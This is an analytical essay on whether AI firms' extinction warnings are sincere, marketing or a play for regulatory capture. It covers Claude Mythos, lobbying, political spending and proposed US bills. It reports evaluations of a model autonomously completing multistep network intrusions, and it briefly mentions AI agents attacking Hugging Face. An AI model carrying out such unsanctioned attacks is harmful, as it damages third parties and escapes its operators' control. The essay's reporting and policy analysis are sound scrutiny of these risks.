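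The companies' main reply is the one Smith reported, that somebody else would build AI if they stopped. Altman made this argument in an email in May 2015, before he had a company to defend. Whether it is a good argument depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose (the figures are invented) that AI built by everyone else carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, that a careful company would halve the risk if it got there first, and that its chance of getting there first is one in four. Joining the race then lowers the risk to 17.5 percent, but it also gives the others a reason to hurry. If their hurrying adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, the careful company has made things worse.

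OpenAI's early days suggest that the hurry is real. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and he asked Musk for permission to raise every salary by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk warned that OpenAI had to get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

Newport rejected the reply on moral grounds. He wrote that one is not entitled to do a bad thing just because somebody else might, and that dealing with China is the government's job. He gave the example of the American biotech industry in the 1990s, which lobbied for limits instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. He granted that Amodei had also called for regulation, but he wanted the companies to stop as well as lobby. The companies disagree with him about whether one of them would do any good by stopping on its own.

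The companies also argue that releasing models early makes them safer, because people get used to each model in turn and ordinary use reveals faults while the stakes are still low. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Amodei made a similar argument when he said the models of 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to teach anyone much. The argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to sell its models would also make it. It holds only while a release can't do lasting damage, so a company that believes it should at some point hold a model back.

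Newport soon moved away from the idea that the companies were pretending. In an interview later that month, PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he again listed possible motives, including recruitment and regulatory capture, but thought the main reason was that people in Silicon Valley simply talk this way. He had noticed that the companies stopped warning about mass unemployment around the time they began talking to bankers about selling shares, and then turned to recursive self-improvement instead. This seemed to him too erratic to be a clever plan.

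In September, after Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic's staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, his colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Newport, who had coined the term "doom trolling," now thought the executives were probably sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guessed that the companies were acting against their own commercial interest, out of a nearly religious hope for superintelligence. He thought they could abandon their riskiest agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. He still doesn't believe that systems of this kind can become superintelligent on their own.

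### GPT-2 and Mythos

AI companies have twice, seven years apart, held back a model because it was supposedly too dangerous, and Amodei had a hand in both decisions. In 2019 OpenAI at first declined to release its language model GPT-2 in full, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* (2026). OpenAI released the full model later that year, and far more powerful models have followed without the predicted disaster.

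OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but people who raise false alarms usually believe them. OpenAI had no product on sale that the warning could promote, though it did need investors and set up a for-profit arm the same year.

The second case is more serious. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had already fixed both. For many others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints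 that would let anyone check later that it had known the details in April.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos to the public. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic was warning about hacking and did not say that Mythos might end humanity, but critics saw the same pattern as in the extinction warnings.

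In *The AI Mythos*, written for the media watchdog FAIR, Naureckas (2026) quoted Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who thought that "wildly overwrought claims" had driven the industry from the beginning. In the rest of the title, Naureckas joked that a company able to destroy the world must be able to do wonders for your hedge fund, which brings back Olson's imaginary customer. In a column that Jonathan Low (2026) reposted on his blog, the columnist accepted that the product was "the real deal" but still called the announcement clever marketing, since nothing makes people want a thing more than withholding it. In September, Merchant (2026) made a broader charge in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, writing that talk of extinction was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

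The best outside evidence on the model itself is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a British government body, gave Mythos expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

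Mythos failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. The test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. A month later, a newer version completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

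Newport told PBS that Mythos was no "revolutionary jump". He has a case on the average number of steps, because the institute itself said the field was already improving quickly. But a network's owner cares whether an intruder completes the attack, and Mythos was the first model to do so. This had worried Anthropic's researchers most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link those into a chain. The danger was real, at least to poorly defended systems, so critics who called the claim hype were mostly wrong about the model.

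Anthropic may also have held Mythos back because of its cost, a reason neither side discusses much. The model was large and so expensive to run that the cost was plausibly interfering with its release, according to the newsletter *AI #162*, which covered an accidental leak of Anthropic's plans. A company that couldn't afford to serve a model to everyone might well prefer to say it was limiting access out of caution. However, OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to attack its models, was "staggered" when he first tried Mythos in February, weeks before the launch. That would place the alarm before the publicity, though the story comes from an insider.

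OpenAI was meanwhile finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). This supports the claim that somebody else would have built such a model, and it means Anthropic's restraint could give the world only a little more time.

In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a version of Mythos with guardrails for general use. Newport asked why it couldn't have added the guardrails in April, and suggested that a jaded observer would call the whole affair a publicity stunt. The speed does look bad, but Anthropic had planned a staged release from the start. It wrote in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, and that it would first try out its safeguards on a less dangerous model.

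Then the Trump administration put the models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to switch off access for a time. Newport saw this as the government calling the company's bluff, but officials who believed the warning could be expected to do the same. Either way, the restriction went well beyond what a company would want if it were only trying to look dangerous.

### Acts that separate belief from pretence

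A company that feared its models and one that was bluffing would both guard their methods and keep building for as long as their rivals did, and either might hold back a model for two months. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and then passed on a friend's remark that nobody can separate justified panic from advertising. The friend was right about Mythos, because we can learn a lot about the model from its release but very little about what Amodei believes. Sutskever's email of January 2016 is better evidence of sincere fear, because it is hard to see why he would have feigned a fear of hard takeoff to his own co-founders, unless it was to please Musk.

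On the other side, Landymore (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that Anthropic put out a commercial in July 2026 about asking "hard questions" of AI, which implies the technology could kill us all. Companies advertise to help their business, so somebody at Anthropic must have thought the message would do the company good. Merchant had alleged much of this in 2023. Anthropic could have had this motive whether or not it believed the message.

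Only a company that believed its warnings would quietly give up a model it could have sold, and outsiders would seldom hear of it. Axios came close to reporting such a case in November. According to Michael Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer thought their strongest models were safe to release, and that some of the argument was about whether to train new ones at all. Keeping those models for internal use would prove little, because the company would still benefit from them. If either company stopped training new models, it would be very hard to keep calling its warnings a sales pitch.

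## The record on regulation

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system on 16 May 2023. That weekend, John Naughton questioned his motives in an Observer column, *When the tech boys start asking for new regulations, you know something's up*. Naughton suggested that Altman might be trying to lock in OpenAI's lead, or might be pleading for help because he could see his industry running out of control, or both. Regulation often strengthens the dominant company, he argued, citing AT&T, which accepted government supervision early in the twentieth century and continued to dominate the American telephone industry until the 1980s.

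The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test than the charge of marketing, because a company that wants a rule has to ask for it. It usually does so in a hearing, a letter or a lobbying paper, and many of these requests eventually become public.

### Two complaints under one name

Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* used the usual image for the charge, a moat. The writer called Altman "very smart and very thoughtful" but doubted that he fully understood what his proposals would do. This version of the charge doesn't require bad intent, because someone can sincerely ask for a law that happens to hurt his competitors. Senator Dick Durbin had called the hearing "historic" because he couldn't recall executives pleading for regulation, but the writer pointed out that technology executives had done so before.

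Writing about the hearing for Bloomberg in *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief’s pledge to work on guardrails?*, Parmy Olson (2023) observed that senators who usually humiliate technology executives had met one who agreed with everything they said. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new regulator himself. Altman said he loved his current job, but that OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations. In *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, a radio program from WNYC Studios, the host Brooke Gladstone compared this to asking the fox to guard the henhouse.

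Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, grouped Google's chief executive with Altman. Four days later, The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) stated the charge most fully. The magazine's anonymous business columnist, who writes as Schumpeter, had visited Anthropic's offices, where the co-founder Jack Clark compared the control of AI to the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 proposal to put atomic weapons under the United Nations.

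The columnist argued that regulation creates expenses that established companies bear most easily, and that it keeps newcomers out. Microsoft was a big investor in OpenAI and Google had a sizeable stake in Anthropic, so the startups were helping the existing giants rather than overthrowing them. If rules protected this arrangement, the giants would use AI mostly to improve the products they already sold, and the technology might be less revolutionary than it could be.

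Open-source AI threatened all this. Meta's model LLaMA had leaked online in March, and volunteers were building on it at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Clark called open-source AI a "very troubling concept" because nobody can control a model once a hostile state or a 17-year-old extortionist has a copy. The column is milder than its headline. The columnist wrote that the companies' requests "may be perfectly justified" by the risks, and ended by suggesting that safety and profit might for once align.

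The complaint changed in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gathered governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. Naughton responded with *AI is not the problem, prime minister – the corporations that control it are*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, agreed. In the Guardian article *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, he and a co-author complained that the summit offered nothing meaningful on reining in the dominant companies. They blamed the organizers for listening to big technology firms more than to civil society and for fixating on "far-fetched existential risks".

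So the critics went from fearing in May that governments would pass rules only the largest companies could afford to fearing in November that governments would leave those companies alone. *The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park Asked the Wrong Questions* (2023), an editorial in the International Journal of Social Quality, raised both concerns. It called on governments to act against the largest companies, but also warned that regulation can backfire because those companies have the lawyers to evade new rules or bend them.

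Both fears are called regulatory capture, but the evidence for them would be opposite kinds of lobbying. A company that wants capture by strict rules will lobby for burdensome laws that its rivals can't meet, while one that wants capture by weak rules will lobby against such laws and offer promises or mild standards of its own instead.

### How a rule can help the firms it binds

The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind the charge of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Before him, economists had mostly thought governments regulated industries for the public's good, with varying success. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

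His reasoning starts with the government's powers to tax people, hand out money, and forbid someone to trade, which companies lack. An industry would like the use of those powers, and politicians need votes and campaign funds, so the two can bargain. Customers far outnumber companies and could in principle outbid the industry. But they don't organize, because each loses only a few dollars from a bad rule and has no reason to spend an afternoon learning about it. The companies do organize, because each gains or loses millions.

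Stigler listed four things an industry might get from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. He tested the third by studying the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads had reason to want low limits, and limits tended to be lower where rail journeys were short enough for trucks to compete. Open-source models are substitutes for OpenAI's models in roughly the way trucks were for trains.

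As an example of barriers to entry, he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares from 1938 and never licensed a new major airline. The conservative radio host Erick Erickson also cited the board in September 2026, in a syndicated column that The Alpena News ran as *Against AI regulatory capture*. Erickson argued that a company unable to repeal a law can instead take control of the officials who enforce it.

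Compliance costs can shut small companies out of a market. Suppose a law requires every AI company to pay for a yearly safety audit that costs $2 million regardless of the company's size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on the audit, while a company with $5 million would spend 40 percent and probably close.

The large company's gain depends on how many small ones there are. If all the customers of one closed firm move to it, it takes in another $5 million. At a profit margin of 30 percent that is $1.5 million, which is less than it paid for the audit. If fifty such firms close, it earns $75 million for the same $2 million. It gains far more if one of the fifty would have grown into a serious rival. (The figures are invented, but any rule with a large fixed cost works this way.)

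Now suppose that the law exempts every company with revenue under $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Audit as share of revenue, no exemption | Audit as share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The small firm now pays nothing and the giant pays the same as before, so the rule slightly favors the small firm. One flaw in the exemption is that a company has to pay the full cost as soon as its revenue passes $500 million, but 0.4 percent of revenue would not stop many companies from growing. California adopted a similar threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the biggest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that have trained a very large model and have revenue above $500 million.

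A revenue exemption doesn't resolve the Economist columnist's worry about open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it later or monitor how people use it. If a law makes the original developer responsible for what others do with the model, or requires the developer to be able to switch it off, open publication becomes very risky for any firm above the revenue threshold, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply fairly easily. Whether such a law would be justified depends on how dangerous the models are, but it would favor OpenAI and Anthropic over a company that gives its models away.

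Erickson's airline example is also weaker than it looks. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly where and at what price. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety, and it continued to do so after Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978. New airlines then appeared quickly, although they all still had to pass safety inspections. The Board had kept them out through its power to refuse a competitor on the grounds that the market already had enough airlines. The nearest equivalent to the Board in AI would be a licensing agency with broad discretion, particularly one staffed by people OpenAI had recommended.

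### What OpenAI asked for

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, quoted the central passage of Altman's 2023 proposal in an opinion piece the next month. According to Wheeler (2023), Altman wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that the agency might be American or global.

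Altman did not give a number for the licensing threshold. When senators pressed him, he said that a good place to draw the line would be models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He acknowledged that the computing power used in training would be easier to measure, but he preferred to go by what a model could do. He also said he didn't want the law to slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects. A week later he and two colleagues published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which proposed that models below a "significant capability threshold" should be exempt from licenses and audits.

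This only partly fits the idea of regulatory capture through strict rules. Under the plan Altman described, the firm with $5 million in revenue would pay nothing unless it built one of the most powerful models in the world, which it couldn't afford to do. The plan could have hurt developers just behind OpenAI, such as a well-funded startup or an open-source project about to catch up. A threshold defined by capability also leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever measures it. In 2023 OpenAI was the company best placed to advise on that, so critics had reason to worry about the agency, even though they were mostly wrong about the small firms.

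The other companies at the hearing and after it didn't behave as the theory predicts. IBM was older and richer than OpenAI and could easily have paid for licenses, but it sent its privacy chief to the same hearing to argue against a new agency and for rules on particular uses of AI. If strict rules helped established companies, IBM would have had reason to support them, though it may have judged that the rules would favor OpenAI over IBM.

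OpenAI had meanwhile been asking for lighter regulation in Europe. In June 2023 Time reported on European Commission documents, including a paper OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. Adopting that position would shift most of the legal burden from OpenAI to its customers.

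On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the senators for licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would "cease operating" in the European Union if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. His threat put pressure on lawmakers to loosen the law. The law as passed puts extra duties on the makers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and spares most open-source models below that threshold. Smaller European companies also got relief, partly because the French and German governments had lobbied for them.

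Altman's positions could have been consistent. He asked Washington for rules on models that nobody had built yet, and in Brussels he resisted rules on a model he was already selling. A sincere person might hold both positions, believing that GPT-3 was harmless but its successors would not be. A company that wanted to look responsible at no immediate cost might also hold both. So the European episode counts against capture through strict rules and is weak evidence for capture through lenient ones.

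By 2025 OpenAI had stopped asking even for future rules. It had opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws on frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 8 May Altman returned to the Senate for his first congressional appearance in two years. Fortune (2025) described a friendly audience and a hearing about beating China, at which Altman stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow America down. He said that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model, a policy fairly close to what he had proposed in 2023, would be "disastrous".

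Gary Marcus, the psychologist and AI critic, had sat beside Altman at the first hearing. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that Altman now "sang an entirely different tune" and was trying to block regulation at every turn. He saw this as part of a wider change, in which Republicans had become less supportive of AI rules and Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws.

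Altman's reversal on licensing is hard to explain if he wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI was much larger in 2025 than in 2023, so a license would have cost it a smaller share of its revenue. It also had more rivals to shut out, and the DeepSeek models had just shown that a cheap, open Chinese competitor could come close to the leaders. These changes should have made him want strict rules more. His reversal is easier to explain if he wanted weak rules, and so tried to shape regulation in 2023, when it looked likely, and to avoid it in 2025, when it looked avoidable.

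In 2025, Altman defended light rules by pointing to China and said little about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the research group AlgorithmWatch, compares the companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies get the same protection by flooding the debate with possible future risks. The comparison fits Bletchley well but fails for 2025, when the companies came closest to getting a ban on state regulation and mostly warned about losing a race.

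### The money

Political spending is better evidence than testimony because it costs money and the spender expects results. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million in commitments. The main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it wants a single national policy instead of many state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier models and was running for Congress.

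OpenAI has kept some distance from the super PAC. Brockman gave his own money, and the company describes its politics separately. In 2026 the newsletter Transformer published reporting by Veronica Irwin under a heading that said OpenAI "isn’t being consistently candid" about the super PAC. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* summarized her findings as showing that the company's statements left out key details.

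Meta set up its own political committees in the autumn of 2025 to support state candidates who oppose strict AI laws, and by February 2026 it planned to spend $65 million, according to the New York Times. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Leading the Future and Meta together had committed about eight times as much.

If large AI companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, Andreessen Horowitz would be expected to spend against those rules, as it has, because it invests in hundreds of startups and newcomers lose when compliance is expensive. But the same theory predicts that Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, and Brockman, who helps run a market leader, would favor strict rules. Their spending suggests that these companies would rather have a light national law, or none. Anthropic is the exception,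 and most of what remains of the charge that AI companies want strict rules to keep out competitors is about Anthropic.

David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, has pressed the capture charge hardest. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-license offices known for long lines. Amodei defended the company on X. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That works against the complaint about slow offices but almost concedes the capture charge, since Stigler argued that the firms already inside a regulated industry tend to thrive.

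The rules Anthropic has supported are a better defense of it. It endorsed SB 53, which has an exemption below $500 million. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate later struck out 99 to 1, and suggested a national transparency standard instead. These measures would do little to crush small competitors, and AI safety advocates have complained that they are too weak in general. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* describes his plan as requiring transparency first, then using what it reveals to write binding rules, because premature laws might turn into "safety theater". The article calls this "dangerously naive" because Amodei thought powerful AI was one or two years away, and it had taken nearly three years from ChatGPT's launch to pass a light transparency law in one state.

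Trade policy gives critics of Anthropic a better argument. Amodei has argued for years for tight American controls on exporting advanced chips to China, where the best downloadable models come from. These controls directly handicap Anthropic's cheapest competitors and have no revenue threshold that exempts anyone, so they come closer to Stigler's barrier against substitutes than anything in SB 53. They may still be wise, and many officials who own no shares in Anthropic support them.

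The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 has a similar effect. If only a few leading companies agree to limit their pace, the others may catch up, but a limit that binds everyone tends to keep the companies in the same order, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was in front. Anthropic would have this commercial advantage whether or not Amodei proposed the slowdown for the reasons he gave.

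### The accord and the bills

Washington has so far relied mainly on promises. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing frontier models and giving the government early access to them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that, the same week, officials were discussing whether the government should own part of the major AI companies, and that Altman had floated handing over some of OpenAI's shares. A government that owned shares in OpenAI could lose money by restricting the company's products, which would be an unusually direct route to regulatory capture.

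Reuters reported on 3 December that the six signatories of the September accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the controls would follow by 31 January 2027. (Reuters lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the six.) So the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone settles what the auditors should check. Financial auditing works partly because the law fixes the accounting rules and punishes auditors who ignore them, whereas a company that misses the accord's deadline breaks no law.

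Of everything the companies have signed or supported, the accord is the best evidence for capture by weak rules. It came when the public was frightened and Congress was drafting bills, and the vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation. It doesn't support the claim of capture by strict rules, because it binds only six large companies and no startups. In the companies' favor, Amodei kept asking for legislation after he signed, which he had no need to do if he was content with weak rules.

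In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The newsletter Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet, but reported that safety advocates were divided over whether it was good enough. By 4 December, Transformer had counted three major proposals, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

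Trahan's own bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders.

Most of the support for these bills comes from Democrats, who have no obvious reason to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from competition. Anthropic had asked in September for a national law that included the power to block unsafe models, and all three bills include that power. Schiff's bill is the closest to the licensing plan that Altman proposed in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have worked hardest to win freedom from state laws, but the bills would let states pass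 stricter rules. The companies would probably have left out that provision if they were writing the bills.

### Stoller's argument and the reply

Matt Stoller, who writes a newsletter about monopoly called BIG, published the most widely read recent version of the capture charge on 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei's essay. The Lever, an investigative news site, and ScheerPost republished it. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argues that the executives of the top AI companies have spent a month engineering "a slow-motion panic". He writes that the executives are about to become very rich from selling shares, but that their businesses are shaky. He says the companies are probably unprofitable and compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese open-source models, and that OpenAI had just cut its prices.

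Stoller grants that the technology is improving and that dangerous events have happened. He objects that frightened legislators will let the people who built it decide how to govern it.

His evidence that the executives engineered the panic is thin. Most of the panic in early September came from Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares, and from Hubinger, who publicly backed him two months before the company went to market. A publicity campaign would be unlikely to open by telling investors there was no plan for the hardest part of the problem.

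The claim about who writes the rules holds up much better. Timothy Carney, a conservative who has long attacked favors for big business, thinks "capture" is the wrong word. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argued that industry doesn't need capture when it has custody, "as the father of the regulations". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Carney and Noah agree on little else, but both are concerned about the industry's influence over regulation, and that concern doesn't depend on the extinction warnings being false.

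Most large AI firms have fought binding rules, as the European paper, SB 1047, the 2025 testimony and the election spending all show. This is the usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture, and it nearly refutes the idea that AI companies as a group want strict laws to use against small competitors. It doesn't answer Stoller, who complains that companies fight binding laws while signing voluntary commitments.

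Stoller thinks the issue to watch is liability, meaning the right of injured people to sue. Sirota (2026), who founded The Lever, took from Stoller's essay the point that Americans have limited the risks of new technologies before by passing liability laws, so nobody needs to defer to the inventors' brilliance. Stoller and David Dayen then took up the subject on their podcast, *Organized Money* (Dayen and Stoller, 2026), where a Colorado legislator, Javier Mabrey, and a lawyer, David Seligman, describe the repeal of the state's AI law. Colorado had been the first state to pass a broad law on AI, and the governor and industry lobbyists helped push through the repeal and a replacement. The hosts say the companies' interventions "boiled down to not wanting to be liable" for their products.

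Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect the makers of frontier models from lawsuits over catastrophes, including ones that killed 100 people or more, if the makers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's support is an unusually clear example of a company accepting a mild duty in return for a valuable protection, and OpenAI's chief executive has warned about catastrophes of this kind.

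Liability is a poor remedy for extinction itself, since nobody would be left to sue, and a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns. It would work better for the smaller disasters a careful company might learn from, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The $2 million audit costs a giant 0.02 percent of its revenue, while the cost of liability grows with the number of people using the product and the power of the model. A giant that wanted rules to suit itself would accept the audit and resist liability. OpenAI has now accepted audits in the accord and resisted liability in Illinois. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act would also apply to Anthropic, and Anthropic's position on it will be stronger evidence than either company's statements about wanting to be regulated.

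## Measured effects on sales, investors and public attention

Most of the columnists assumed that frightening talk sells AI, but Parmy Olson said outright that it had. In *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Bloomberg, 9 April 2026), Olson called it a paradoxical strategy for technology leaders to talk up the dangers of their own products, and added that "it's worked brilliantly". It should be possible to check that claim against sales, share prices or surveys.

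### Olson's examples

Singapore's Straits Times reprinted Olson's column as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Olson cited Altman's 2023 statement that "we face existential risk". She thought such talk had become passé by 2026, and that Altman and his peers had moved on to warning that AI would destroy jobs and threaten computer security. She also cited Amodei's statement in January that half of junior office jobs could disappear within one to five years. Anthropic later restricted Mythos to chosen partners. Olson called the evidence about Mythos "unsettling", so she wasn't accusing Anthropic of making it up.

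These examples show that the message changed, but not that anyone bought anything because of it. Olson writes that the strategy worked, "unfortunately" for the industries and companies that people thought AI would disrupt. But that is an effect on firms AI might replace, not on AI companies' sales. Those firms' shareholders may have been frightened by Amodei's predictions, or by seeing the software do legal work.

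Her column of two months earlier, *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026), has a better example of fear working as an advertisement. It describes a post by Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur and investor, that had more than 80 million views on X. Shumer predicted that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code would soon displace lawyers and wealth managers, and advised readers to practice using AI for an hour a day. The post would make an excellent advertisement for Anthropic, since it names the company's product, frightens readers and recommends the product as the remedy. But Shumer doesn't run a frontier AI company, he warned of unemployment, not extinction, and the view count doesn't show how many people subscribed.

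Five months after Olson's April column, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had put extinction warnings back on front pages. In October, Serazio (2026) repeated the marketing charge in Fortune, arguing in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. They can, but that doesn't show that they did. Anthropic's share sale is the best place to check, because investors pay for what they expect a company to become.

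### Investors in September

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a share sale to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so the September warnings didn't prompt the sale. A cynic could still point out that Amodei knew a sale was coming when he published his essay.

On 10 September, two days before the essay, Semafor called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) and wondered how the company's lawyers would word it. The following Monday, Primack (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, that the IPO timetable had not changed and that investors were just as afraid of missing out as a week earlier. If that is right, the most widely read extinction warnings in three years neither drove investors away nor drew them in. But this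 is one reporter's reading of a few days, and investors already clamoring for shares could hardly become keener.

Primack also relayed two cynical arguments for buying. One was that slowing down would cut Anthropic's spending on computing and so improve its accounts. The other was that anyone who believed the accusation of regulatory capture would probably want the shares. An investor might therefore pay more after a warning because he expects it to bring rules that help Anthropic, even if he doesn't think AI is dangerous or especially powerful. In that case, a rise in the price would support the capture charge rather than the marketing charge, but nobody could tell from the price alone which charge it supported.

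On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that he thought a sale would come at an "ill-advised moment", given the work the company still had to do on safety and with governments. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, connected the remark with the doomsday fears of the previous few days. If fear of AI sold shares, that week should have been a good time to offer them. But OpenAI had already been leaning toward a 2027 listing, according to Primack, so Altman gave up little by announcing the delay, and the announcement made him look responsible.

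### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX, according to an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long, about four and a half times as long as Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

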